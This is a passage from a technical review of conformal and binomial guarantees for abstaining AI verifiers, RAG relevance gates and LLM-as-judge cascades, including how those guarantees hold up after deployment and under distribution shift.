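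The language model behind the gate can also decline, so the 84 are not all wrong answers. Without the gate, the largest model tested, with seven billion parameters, answered 75 of the 300 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. Adding the gate lowered the selective error from 29% to 24% but also removed 7 of the 75 correct answers. The model alone declined 77% of the on-topic unanswerable questions, counting empty replies as abstentions, and the gate raised this to 84%. Planted false passages can also be relevant, and in this study their average similarity was 0.80, above the threshold of about 0.50.

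The 10% limit on refusals holds on average over calibration sets. With 50 answerable calibration questions, the true refusal rate is above 10% for about 43% of calibration sets. In the experiment, the gate let through at least 90% of the answerable test questions in only 61% of splits. An engineer who wants the refusal rate to be at most 10% with 90% probability has to set the threshold at the second-lowest of the 50 scores instead of the fifth-lowest. This lower threshold also lets through more unanswerable questions.

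### Calibrating on irrelevant evidence

To limit how many irrelevant cases pass, the engineer can calibrate on such cases. Suppose she has 99 claims for which the search found only irrelevant passages, and she wants at most 5% of such claims to pass. She sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest of their scores and accepts only claims that score higher. By the same ranking argument, a new irrelevant case then passes with probability 5%.

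This bounds one kind of false acceptance, but not the share of passing cases that are irrelevant, which depends on how common irrelevant cases are. Suppose the gate passes 5% of irrelevant cases and 60% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 claims are irrelevant cases, 325 claims pass and 25 of them (7.7%) are irrelevant. If 900 are irrelevant cases, 105 pass and 45 of them (43%) are irrelevant. The bound also does not cover errors a verifier makes by misreading relevant evidence.

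*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) sets one score threshold at a percentile of the scores of passages from the wrong documents. It also uses a conformal threshold that keeps correct passages with probability 1−α, and concludes that a passage scoring above this threshold comes from the right source with the same probability. That does not follow, because even when a threshold keeps 90% of correct passages, the share of kept passages that are correct can have almost any value.

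A threshold set for single passages also gives a weaker guarantee for whole questions. If each irrelevant passage has a 5% chance of passing and the search returns ten, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%. The engineer should therefore calibrate on the highest score for each question, which is the score the gate uses.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of irrelevant case in the calibration set. If the similarities in the Raspberry Pi study followed normal curves with the reported averages and spreads, a threshold of about 0.52 would let through 5% of questions from outside the collection but about 69% of on-topic unanswerable questions. Raising the threshold to about 0.69 would let through only 5% of the on-topic unanswerable questions, but only one answerable question in ten would pass. Calibration cannot fix this, because the scores of answerable and on-topic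 unanswerable questions overlap too much.

### Certifying a relevance threshold and a confidence threshold together

To bound the selective error, the engineer has to label the system's answers that pass the gate. A wrong verdict counts as an error whether the evidence was irrelevant, insufficient or misread. The binomial methods from the section on certificates apply directly. They also work with two thresholds, where the system answers only if both the relevance score and the verifier's confidence in its verdict are high enough.

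The engineer fixes a grid of threshold pairs in advance, such as the 20 pairs formed by five relevance thresholds and four confidence thresholds. She then applies the union bound to the pairs as she would to single thresholds, computing each pair's Clopper–Pearson limit at δ/20 from the calibration claims that reach both thresholds. Among the pairs whose limits meet the target, she chooses the one that lets the verifier answer the most claims.

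Suppose the engineer has 1,000 labelled claims, a 10% target and δ = 10%. Five of her 20 pairs might look like this:

| Relevance threshold | Confidence threshold | Claims answered | Wrong | Upper limit | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 780 | 100 | 16.2% | no |
| None | 0.9 | 380 | 27 | 11.2% | no |
| 0.50 | 0.7 | 620 | 50 | 11.3% | no |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 500 | 30 | 9.3% | yes |
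| 0.60 | 0.7 | 420 | 23 | 9.0% | yes |

If these are the best of the 20, she chooses 0.50 and 0.8 and answers half of the claims. In this example, using confidence alone does worse, even at 0.9, because it keeps some confident verdicts based on irrelevant evidence.

Testing every pair in the grid makes each test stricter. If she had fixed the pair 0.50 and 0.7 in advance and tested only that one, its limit would have been just under 10%, and she could have answered 62% of the claims. She can make the tests less strict by choosing the relevance threshold on separate data and testing only the four confidence thresholds. With a 10% target, the minimum number of error-free answers needed to pass then falls from 51 to 36. Alternatively, she can use the fixed-sequence testing of *Learn then Test*, but pairs of thresholds have no natural order from strict to lenient, since one pair can be stricter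 on relevance and another on confidence.

Another option is to merge the two scores into one. Joren and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from the model's stated confidence and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the context was sufficient. Engineers can certify a threshold on the combined score in the usual way, provided they train the regression on data they don't use for certification.

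### Relevance thresholds in practice

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that listens to conversations and checks spoken claims about traffic law or allergies against official texts. A claim detector first picks out speech that seems to contain a claim. The claim must then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.544 with some passage before a language model gives the verdict. This threshold was the lowest score of any claim in the development data. Choosing it this way is an extreme form of calibration on answerable cases and comes with no guarantee.

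The detector and the relevance check together passed 112 of 117 new traffic claims and stopped all 30 everyday sentences. However, 3 of 20 remarks that were typical of a traffic stop but made no legal claim still got a verdict. When the researchers sent the remarks straight to the language model, it labeled "license and registration please" as supported by a registration statute. The remark is about the same subject as the statute, so similarity is a poor guide to whether it contains anything to check.

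Forcha and colleagues also tested the language model on 141 traffic claims held out from development. It gave a definite verdict on 102 and got 5 wrong, calling a true claim false or a false claim true. Without retrieved law, the same model made 20 such errors. The binomial upper limit on the error rate for 5 errors in 102 verdicts is 8.9% with δ = 10%. These labelled outcomes therefore support a bound on selective error, which the 0.544 threshold does not, but the bound applies only to claims like the ones the researchers wrote themselves.

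In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) replaced topical similarity with a model that estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. One of their examples is the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. The two versions are almost identical in wording and equally relevant, but the first supports the claim and the second refutes it.

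Their method returns a set of supporting passages and a set of refuting ones. For each calibration claim with known support, it records the highest support probability among the truly supporting passages. It then uses the ranking argument again to set a threshold that this best passage passes for at least 90% of new claims. It treats refuting passages the same way. On VitaminC, which pairs claims with different versions of Wikipedia text, the sets contained a true supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one, and a true refuting passage for 92.9%.

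The guarantee assumes that the search has found such a passage, and it does not cover claims for which none exists. A support set held 3.3 passages on average, fewer than half of which truly supported the claim. To reach 90%, the threshold had to admit any passage with a support probability of about 8% or more. The system abstained on only 0.4% of claims, which did little harm on VitaminC because every test claim had evidence on at least one side.

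Jenkins and Cardei then applied the same thresholds to a live system. It searched 15,000 passages, wrote answers to 60 questions and split the answers into claims, many of which were statements about missing information. The search found no evidence either way for 142 of the 194 claims, and the system abstained on none of those 142. Among the claims with no supporting passage, it labelled 54.5% "supported". The 8% threshold probably explains much of this, since one of the eight passages per question will often look slightly supportive. On FEVER, another set of claims based on Wikipedia, the calibrated threshold was about 60%, and the system abstained on 73% of the claims that lacked evidence.

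A relevance threshold can also remove passages without deciding whether to answer. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits retrieved documents into short snippets and sets a threshold that keeps a chosen share of the relevant ones. The paper tests two scores, cosine similarity and a relevance rating from GPT-4o. The table shows how much text each score removed on NeuCLIR, a test collection for document search, and the F1 score of the answers a language model then wrote. Without filtering, F1 was 0.69.

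| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Removed by similarity | F1 | Removed by GPT-4o rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22% | 0.72 | 47% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.70 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 53% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.68 |

Removing more than half of the text barely changed the quality of the answers. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast their method with fixed similarity cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, but the share varied between queries with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Calibration does not remove that variation, because the calibrated similarity threshold is also a fixed cutoff and the guarantee covers only the average over snippets.

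Snippets retrieved for the same topic resemble each other, so snippets from a new topic are not exchangeable with the calibration snippets, which also weakens the average guarantee. Moreover, a language model assigned the relevance labels, and people reviewed only a tenth of them, so "relevant" here means relevant in that model's judgement. Measured with these labels, the observed shares met the targets on both collections tested.

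### When a second score is needed

Relevance works well as a first filter when most of the questions a system cannot answer are about other subjects. At the pass rates from the Raspberry Pi study, if half the incoming questions were answerable and half were outside the collection, 12% of the questions that passed would have no answer in the evidence. If the unanswerable half were on-topic instead, 44% would have no answer. An engineer can estimate which situation she faces by labelling a few dozen of the questions that pass.

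A first gate also saves computing time. On the Raspberry Pi, search took a median of 0.7 seconds per question, and the whole process took 50 seconds with the largest model. Stopping 125 of the study's 300 questions at the gate would save well over an hour. This is worthwhile even if a later score prevents most of the wrong answers.

The later score has to measure whether the evidence answers the question, and not every check does. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a small model that estimated whether a passage implied the answer. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.64. They also checked whether the answer's words appeared in a retrieved passage. For the largest model, the words appeared for 96% of correct answers, but also for 96% of answers to on-topic unanswerable questions, because the model copied real text that did not answer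 the question.

Scores designed to measure whether the evidence is sufficient have done better. The SURE-RAG system uses a model to compare each passage with the proposed answer, then combines the results into measures of coverage, conflict and uncertainty. It labelled answers as supported, refuted or lacking evidence with an average F1 of 0.91 on a test built from questions that need several facts, compared with 0.65 for averaging the passage scores. A single model given all the passages together scored 0.89, so most of the benefit seems to come from considering the evidence as a whole.

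The paper also reports that the share of unsafe answers at 30% coverage fell from 25.9% to 16.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the data. If each of the 900 questions appears once with full evidence, only about 22% of the 4,026 examples are safe to answer, so even a perfect score would give about 25% unsafe answers at 30% coverage. The lower figure must come from a sample with a different mix or from another way of counting coverage. The system also did poorly on HaluBench, a test of whether answers contain unsupported statements. Its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o, so a sufficiency score needs testing on the kind of errors that will occur in use.

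The combined score from Joren and colleagues raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 10% in the best case, at low coverage on HotpotQA. It did not help the Gemma model on the harder Musique questions, where the model answered only 18% correctly and the regression gave the sufficiency judgement no weight. Answering only when the context is sufficient would also discard the many correct answers that models give without sufficient context.

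Chen and colleagues' system adds pieces of evidence about a video until a language model judges them sufficient, and abstains if the evidence runs out. With Claude Sonnet 4, it used 4.5 pieces on average instead of 27.7, with almost the same F1 (0.51 against 0.52). Allowing the system to abstain nearly doubled the share of insufficient cases it recognised, compared with the same search forced to give a verdict.

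A verifier can lose coverage even when it has complete evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, examined 34 claims that their system had labelled "not enough information" although the correct verdict was definite. The system had found complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the language model abstained on 15 and gave a definite verdict on 18, which the system's validation rules then overturned. Better search or a more lenient relevance threshold would not have recovered these answers. An engineer whose system abstains too often should check the evidence behind a sample of abstentions before adjusting the relevance threshold.

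## How have these guarantees performed for verifiers and judges of AI output?

Developers often use a language model as a judge, such as to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. The judge replaces human raters, so any disagreement with them counts as an error. The gates described so far work here too, with a sample of human verdicts as the calibration set.

### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built such a judge from three models of different prices. They estimated its confidence with a method called Simulated Annotators. The judge sees the same pair of answers five times, each time with five example comparisons and a human annotator's choices on them, and predicts what that annotator would choose. Its probabilities are averaged over the five prompts to give the verdict and the confidence, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators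 disagree.

On AlpacaEval, a set of requests to chat assistants, this raised the AUROC of GPT-4's confidence from 0.64 to 0.72. The AUROC was still 0.71 when the choices in the examples were random, so imitating real people explains little of the gain. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, the real choices mattered more, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.73 for random ones.

For one judge, the threshold comes from exact binomial limits and fixed-sequence testing, starting at a very high confidence such as 0.999. With three judges, calibration works as follows:

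1. Calibrate the cheapest judge, Mistral-7B, on all 500 labelled comparisons, using a third of δ.
2. Remove the comparisons that Mistral-7B accepts, and calibrate GPT-3.5 on the rest with another third.
3. Do the same for GPT-4 on what remains. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. All three limits hold with probability at least 1−δ, by the union bound. The proof has a small gap, because it treats the comparisons left for GPT-3.5 as a fresh sample, even though the labels of some of them helped set Mistral-7B's threshold by making its last test fail. The resulting error is probably on the safe side, since comparisons that one judge gets wrong tend to be hard for the next.

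The best-known result comes from a subset of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbot answers. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with the human votes about 78% of the time. The cascade, which sends a comparison to GPT-4 only when two cheaper models abstain, agreed with them over 80% of the time on the 79.1% of comparisons it judged. Out of every 1,000 comparisons, the cheaper models settled about 697, GPT-4 settled 94 of the remaining 303, and 209 got no verdict.

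Some of the reported averages are surprisingly close to the target. In a version with one simulated annotator, the cascade judged 77.6% of comparisons with 80.2% agreement on average, and 90.5% of runs reached the 80% target. But with about 388 accepted comparisons in calibration, even a single exact test at δ = 10% requires observed agreement of at least about 83%. A procedure with that margin should usually exceed its target by more.

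At a 15% target, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 43% less than querying GPT-4 five times, but 2.8 times as much as querying it once. With one simulated annotator, it cost a third less than a single GPT-4 query, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

"Human agreement" is also hard to interpret, because the Chatbot Arena data has one vote per comparison and people often disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five further votes on each of 600 comparisons. On those the cascade accepted at a 10% target, an average of 90% of voters sided with the majority, so even a judge that always predicted the majority would disagree with about one vote in ten. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers judges of code summaries and commit messages, found that when raters disagree with each other, combining their votes into one label often makes a model look as good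 as the human raters, or better.

### Asking in both orders

Language-model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) therefore ask the judge about each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and average the two probabilities. A judge that always picks the first answer gets an average near 50% and abstains. This takes two queries instead of five. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the method also ranked verdicts better than Simulated Annotators did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.60).

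*SCOPE* sets the threshold with the running-total shortcut that Wang, Ye and colleagues showed can let the error rate exceed its target, so the paper's theorem does not hold in general. The problem did not appear in the tests. With 1,000 calibration pairs and a 10% target, the average error over 1,000 splits was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four models on all three data sets. But the method is designed to limit only the average error, and with averages this close to 10%, many individual splits must have exceeded the target.

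Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest model on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, another set of comparisons. The larger model rarely needed to abstain because its error rate without abstention was 10.6%.

On MT-Bench, the smallest model reached 24.6%, compared with 10.2% for a baseline that tuned its threshold without a correction. The gain comes from a better score, since the baseline used the judge's probability from a single order. The correction can't explain the gain, because with the same score it can only remove verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also left out pairs that people had judged a tie. Such pairs can't be identified in advance when a judge is in use, and the reported error rates don't cover them.

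### Catching unsupported citations

AI research assistants sometimes cite passages that do not support their sentences. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, describe a guard that scores each sentence against its cited passage and flags citations with low scores. They set the threshold by the ranking argument, using only the unsupported citations in the calibration data, so that the guard flags a new unsupported citation with probability at least 90%.

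This guarantee bounds the catch rate, so on average the guard misses at most 10% of unsupported citations. Like the relevance threshold calibrated on irrelevant evidence, it does not determine the rate a reader needs, here the share of unflagged citations that are unsupported. That share also depends on how common unsupported citations are and how many supported ones the guard flags. The table shows three cases, each with 1,000 citations and a catch rate of exactly 90%.

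| Unsupported citations | Good citations flagged | Unsupported, no flag | Good, no flag | Unsupported share of those without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 500 | 90% (random score) | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In the last row, the guard meets its guarantee by flagging 90% of all citations, and the rest are no more likely to be supported than before. The guarantee does limit the joint error, which is the share of all citations that are unsupported and unflagged. The guard misses at most 10% of unsupported citations, so this share is also at most 10%.

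The catch rate matched its target on held-out data from QASA, a set of questions about research papers. The unsupported examples in QASA were other passages from the same paper, which are easy to spot. On SciFact claims that people had labelled as unsupported, a threshold set to catch 90% caught only 37%, and one set to catch 98% caught 61%. Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on unsupported citations from the system in use, which means flagging more citations.

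With the QASA threshold, the guard flagged 3.3% of citations from the research assistant OpenScholar and 6.1% from another, PaperQA2. These low rates may mean that the guard missed unsupported citations. If 10% of OpenScholar's citations were unsupported, flagging 3.3% could catch at most a third of them. The true share is hard to establish, because estimates from five verifiers for the same outputs ranged from about 3% to 18%.

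### Looking again before abstaining

A system that is unsure can sometimes gather more evidence instead of abstaining. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, tried this with models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their score measures how much more probable a claim becomes when the model is given the image instead of a black rectangle. If the score is borderline, the system also scores the claim on five enlarged parts of the image and keeps the highest score.

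A second look can raise the scores of false claims as well as true ones. When the researchers kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target on all 300 splits. The remedy is to calibrate on the final scores, after any second look. The rule that selects claims for a second look must also not depend on the calibration data, although the engineer can choose among several fixed rules if she corrects for the search.

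Xu and colleagues tested seven such rules at 17 thresholds each, using 1,500 calibration claims. They applied a union bound to all 119 combinations and set δ = 10%. The table gives average certified coverage for claims that an object is present.

| Target | Abstain only | Abstain only, with the same correction | Look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 24% | 42% |

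At 5%, testing so many combinations hurts more than looking again helps. A certificate then needs at least 139 accepted calibration claims with no errors, or 9.3% of the set. Since average coverage was 6%, many splits must have produced no certificate.

The method also worked on captions that the model wrote itself, in which 20.6% of the tested claims were false. At a 10% target, coverage rose from 24% to 34%. At a 20% target, coverage was 75% with abstention alone, and looking again did not help.

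The most useful change to the image depends on the claim being checked. Removing the image does little to test whether one object is left of another, because both objects are present whether the claim is true or false. Comparing the image with its mirror image, in which a true claim becomes false, raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning images upside down to check "above" and "below" did no better than chance, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's unfamiliarity with upside-down images.

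### Gates without a proof

Other systems use a tuned threshold or let the model decide when to decline, and have no proven guarantee on the error rate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. Jev costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, against $12 for GPT-6 Astra. The paper's system accepts Jev's confident verdicts and passes the rest to GPT-6. It aims to match GPT-6's accuracy rather than meet a fixed error rate.

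With a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent 31% of 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On two new and harder kinds of comparison, it sent 74% to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the fee. Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was.

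Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested Jev on 495 claims that people had checked against documents. They disclose that they work for a company that sells claim verification. At the strictest of seven gates, Jev answered 35.2% of the claims, and 97.1% of its "supported" verdicts were correct.

That figure leaves out mistaken "unsupported" verdicts. The reported rates imply that 2 of about 69 "supported" verdicts and roughly 12 of the 105 "unsupported" verdicts were wrong, so the selective error was about 8%. The 97.1% is also uncertain. If the claims are treated as independent draws, 2 errors in 69 give a binomial upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate of "supported" verdicts with δ = 10%, or 11% after a union bound over the seven gates.

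In the same study, a cascade that ran a cheap model and passed about 30% of claims to GPT-6 cost a third as much as GPT-6 alone. Its average accuracy on supported and unsupported claims was 74.1%, against 73.8% for GPT-6 alone. Passing on a random 31% of claims scored 73.4%, and the sample is too small to separate these figures. The saving therefore came from using the cheap model more often, and the study could not show that choosing claims by that model's confidence improved accuracy. The cascade also approved 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6.

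In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026), a language model searches for evidence and chooses between "confirmed", "refuted" and "uncertain", with no threshold for abstaining. It chose "uncertain" for 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the others. The same model with web search and no option to decline was right on 97.9% of all 95. Both versions made two errors, so declining six claims did not reduce the number of errors.

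An engineer could still certify a system like Yang's. Once she freezes the model and its instructions, there is only one fixed rule for answering "uncertain", so the binomial limit applies without a correction for searching among rules. If the claims were a random sample of those the system will be used on, 2 errors in 89 would give an upper limit of 5.9% on the error rate. But if that limit is too high, she can't make the system more cautious by raising a threshold, because it doesn't have one.

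An untested abstention gate can raise the error rate on the questions a model does answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, all six language models tested on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, had a higher error rate when they answered 80% of the questions (80% coverage) than when they answered all of them. The most accurate model's error rate rose from 44% to 46%. The paper also reports about 50% error at 80% coverage on SciFact, but these results are hard to use because the accuracy and F1 scores fit only a test set in which every claim is labeled "not enough information".

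### What the proof adds

The table compares the studies. All the proofs that bound selective error use δ = 10%.

| Study and data | Proven bound | Calibration labels | Target | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Selective error | 500 | 15% | 63% | Target met in 91% of splits |
| Jung and colleagues, TL;DR | Selective error | 500 | 10% | 56% | Target met in 91% of splits |
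| Xu and colleagues, objects in images | Selective error | 1,500 | 10% | 32% | Target met in all splits |
| Goo and colleagues, QASA | Catch rate, on average | Up to 1,375 unsupported citations | 90% caught | 94–97% unflagged in use | 90% caught |
| Badshah and colleagues, MT-Bench, 70B model | None that holds in general | 1,000 | 10% | 54% | 9.8% error on average |
| Li and colleagues, new comparisons | None | 100 per data set | GPT-6's accuracy | 26% settled by Jev | Target matched |
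| Do Rosario and Atef | None | No separate set | None | 35% | About 8% error |
| Yang | None | None | None | 94% | 2.2% error |

The benefit of a proven guarantee is clearest in studies that also tested a threshold at which the observed error just met the target. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 with such a threshold met the 15% target in only 54% of splits, at 61% coverage. In the image study, the error under a similar rule exceeded the 10% target in 47% of splits. Both results are expected, because without a margin the true error is about as likely to be above the target as below it.

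The margin reduces coverage. In the image study, the uncertified rule covered 45% of claims, compared with 32% for the certified one. In the GPT-4 comparison, the certified system did not have lower coverage, but it also had two more judges.

Methods without a full proof can still provide some of this benefit. Li and colleagues found that choosing the threshold by observed accuracy gave about a 45% risk of falling more than two points behind GPT-6. Choosing it by a lower confidence limit on accuracy, with about 100 labels, reduced that risk to about 5%.

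When error rates exceed their target, the excess is often small. In the *SCOPE* experiments, thresholds without a margin gave average errors of 10.1% to 12.4% for a 10% target. An operator may prefer the extra coverage from omitting the margin if 12% error is acceptable, but needs the margin if she has promised her customers 10%.

### What happens to the declined cases

The cases that a gate declines are usually harder than average. GPT-6 was right on 94% of the cases where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, but on only 75% of the rest. Suppose the fact-checker from the first section answers 600 of 1,000 claims with 5% errors and passes the other 400 to a stronger model that gets 25% of them wrong. The fact-checker's 30 errors and the stronger model's 100 give users an overall error rate of 13%. *Trust or Escalate* avoids this by letting the last judge in its cascade abstain too.

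Goo and colleagues try to repair flagged citations before involving a person. Their guard searches the passages the assistant has already retrieved for a better one, which the verifier then checks. On QASA, where a supporting passage always exists, a simple word-matching search ranked it first 69% of the time. In real outputs, most flagged sentences had no supporting passage, so the guard marked them as unverified and left them for a reviewer.

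People may also find the declined cases hard to settle. When the *Trust or Escalate* cascade declined a comparison, 82% of voters sided with the majority, compared with 90% when it accepted one, so a single extra vote is less informative on the declined comparisons.

Human review can also cost far more than the judge. Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $15 an hour. If a comparison takes two minutes, one human vote costs 50 cents, and one vote on each of the 209 comparisons declined per 1,000 costs about $105. GPT-6 could judge all 1,000 for about $12. At these prices, raising coverage by three percentage points would save about $15 in human review, which is more than the total cost of the judge.

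## When does the guarantee stop holding after deployment?

A certificate applies to one system and one source of cases. After deployment, users bring other kinds of cases, and developers rewrite prompts or start picking the best of several outputs. Any of these changes can push the error rate above the target. Most remedies require more labels or reduce coverage.

### New tasks and new prompts

Balaji applied the scores and thresholds he had set on GSM8K's school math problems, unchanged, to the same models' answers to science questions, everyday-knowledge questions, yes-or-no questions and logic puzzles. This gave 72 combinations of model, task and score. The target was each model's base error rate on GSM8K. The base error rate on the new task was above the target in 45 combinations, and the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of those. It did not exceed the target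 in any of the other 27 combinations, where the new task was easier.

Meeting the target on the easier tasks is little evidence that the gates work, because answering everything would have met it too. Across all 72 combinations, the median error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the new task's base error rate, so the gates hardly reduced the error rate. The table gives four examples that use the probe of the model's activations as the score.

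| Model | New task | Target | Base error on new task | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Logic puzzles | 34% | 63% | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes-or-no questions | 10% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Everyday knowledge | 16% | 20% | 52% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Science questions | 16% | 7% | 60% | 6% |

Kotte moved thresholds between data sets for the same task, for example from extracting names in news articles to extracting them in social media posts. With a 10% target, the error rate was too high in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing. The models' base error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%, so even with a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the system would have had to withhold at least a third of its answers. However, many of the transferred thresholds had probably never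 qualified for a certificate, because valid certificates at 10% were very rare on the original data sets. The failures are therefore not clean evidence that the transfer broke a guarantee.

A change to the system can raise the error rate as much as a change in the cases. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with a target error rate of 10%, then switched to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among the answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Switching to a more formally worded prompt did not require a new threshold.

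### New labels or new weights

The most reliable remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new source. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects, to ARC-Challenge. With a threshold set only on new labels, coverage grew as follows:

| New labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

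The zero is unavoidable because a 10% target with δ = 5% needs at least 29 accepted cases. The other figures are somewhat optimistic because the procedure searches 100 thresholds without the correction described in the section on certificates.

If only the mix of cases has changed, an engineer can reuse her old labels. Weighted conformal prediction, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019), weights each calibration case by how much more or less common its kind has become. Suppose medical claims were 200 of the 1,000 calibration claims but are half of those in use. Each medical claim gets a weight of 50%/20% = 2.5, and each other claim gets 50%/80% = 0.625. If the gate let through 20 medical errors and 10 other errors in calibration, the joint error there was 3%. The weighted estimate is (20 × 2.5 + 10 × 0.625)/1,000, or 5.6%.

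The conformal rule then adds up weights instead of counting cases, and it counts the new case as a full loss multiplied by that case's weight. If the weights are correct, the average guarantee holds for the new mix. An engineer who needs a binomial certificate can instead keep all 200 medical claims and a random quarter of the other 800. This leaves 400 claims in the new proportions, and the usual limit applies to them.

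Reweighting therefore reduces the effective sample size. It also cannot correct for a kind of claim that was absent from calibration, or for a system that has become worse at the same claims, for instance because the facts have changed. The engineer usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled cases, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. In the MMLU-Pro transfer, estimated weights raised Llama's coverage from 29% to 38% without any new labels, but Salem and colleagues give no error rates for that comparison, so the extra answers may have pushed the error rate above the target.

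### Adjusting the threshold as answers come in

Sometimes the right answer becomes known soon after each decision. Gibbs and Candès designed a method for this situation in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It builds each prediction set at a working level α_t, which starts at the target α, and updates the level once the true label arrives:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

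Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 hits undo one miss.

The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates. The total change in the level is γ times the sum of the differences α − err_t. The level cannot go far outside 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the set contains every label and cannot miss, and at 1 or above, the set is empty and always misses. After T cases, the miss rate is therefore within about 1/(γT) of the target. With γ = 0.01, that is about 1 percentage point after 10,000 cases but 10 points after 1,000. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that the result assumes nothing about the data's distribution, so it holds without exchangeability.

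However, the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream. A system that returned every label in 95% of cases and an empty set in the rest would meet a 5% target exactly. Misses can also cluster in a single month. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses shorter periods by bounding how far the working level can differ from the ideal one. The 2021 analysis had a similar bound, but it required the size of the shift to be known, assumed a particular model of how the data change, and did not allow retraining. The 2022 method requires none of these conditions.

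For a gate, the equivalent update raises the threshold by γ(1 − α) after a wrong answer and lowers it by γα after a right answer or an abstention. The same sum then limits the long-run joint error, though the selective error can be much higher if the system seldom answers. Because abstentions lower the threshold, a system that has stopped answering because its cases became harder will gradually start answering them again. If the threshold is instead left unchanged after abstentions, the long-run limit applies to selective error, but the system will never answer again if the threshold rises above every score.

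Kotte reports that the error rate also exceeded the target with an adaptive threshold in 14 of the 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes he tried. As printed, though, his update lowers the threshold after errors, so the system answers more often when it should answer less. In 13 of the 16 runs it answered either more than 80% of the cases or fewer than 10%, as one would expect from an update in the wrong direction. The test therefore doesn't show how well the correct update would have done.

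### Monitors that are valid at every step

An engineer can also keep the threshold fixed and monitor the error rate. One way is to reverse the betting test from the section on certificates, so that the gambler bets that the error rate is above the target. With a 5% target, she might triple her money after each wrong answer and lose about 10.5% of it after each right one. If every answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, these bets are at best fair, so the probability that $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1%. The engineer can therefore check after every answer and raise an alarm at $100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

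If the error rate jumps to 15%, the alarm sounds after roughly 66 answers. A rise to 8% is much harder to detect. These particular bets lose money on average at 8%, and even bets designed for that rate need about 570 answers. The money also dwindles while the system is working well, which delays a later alarm. The engineer should therefore restart the monitor regularly, although each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm. The labels can come from a random sample of the answers, but she has to keep paying for them as long as the system runs.

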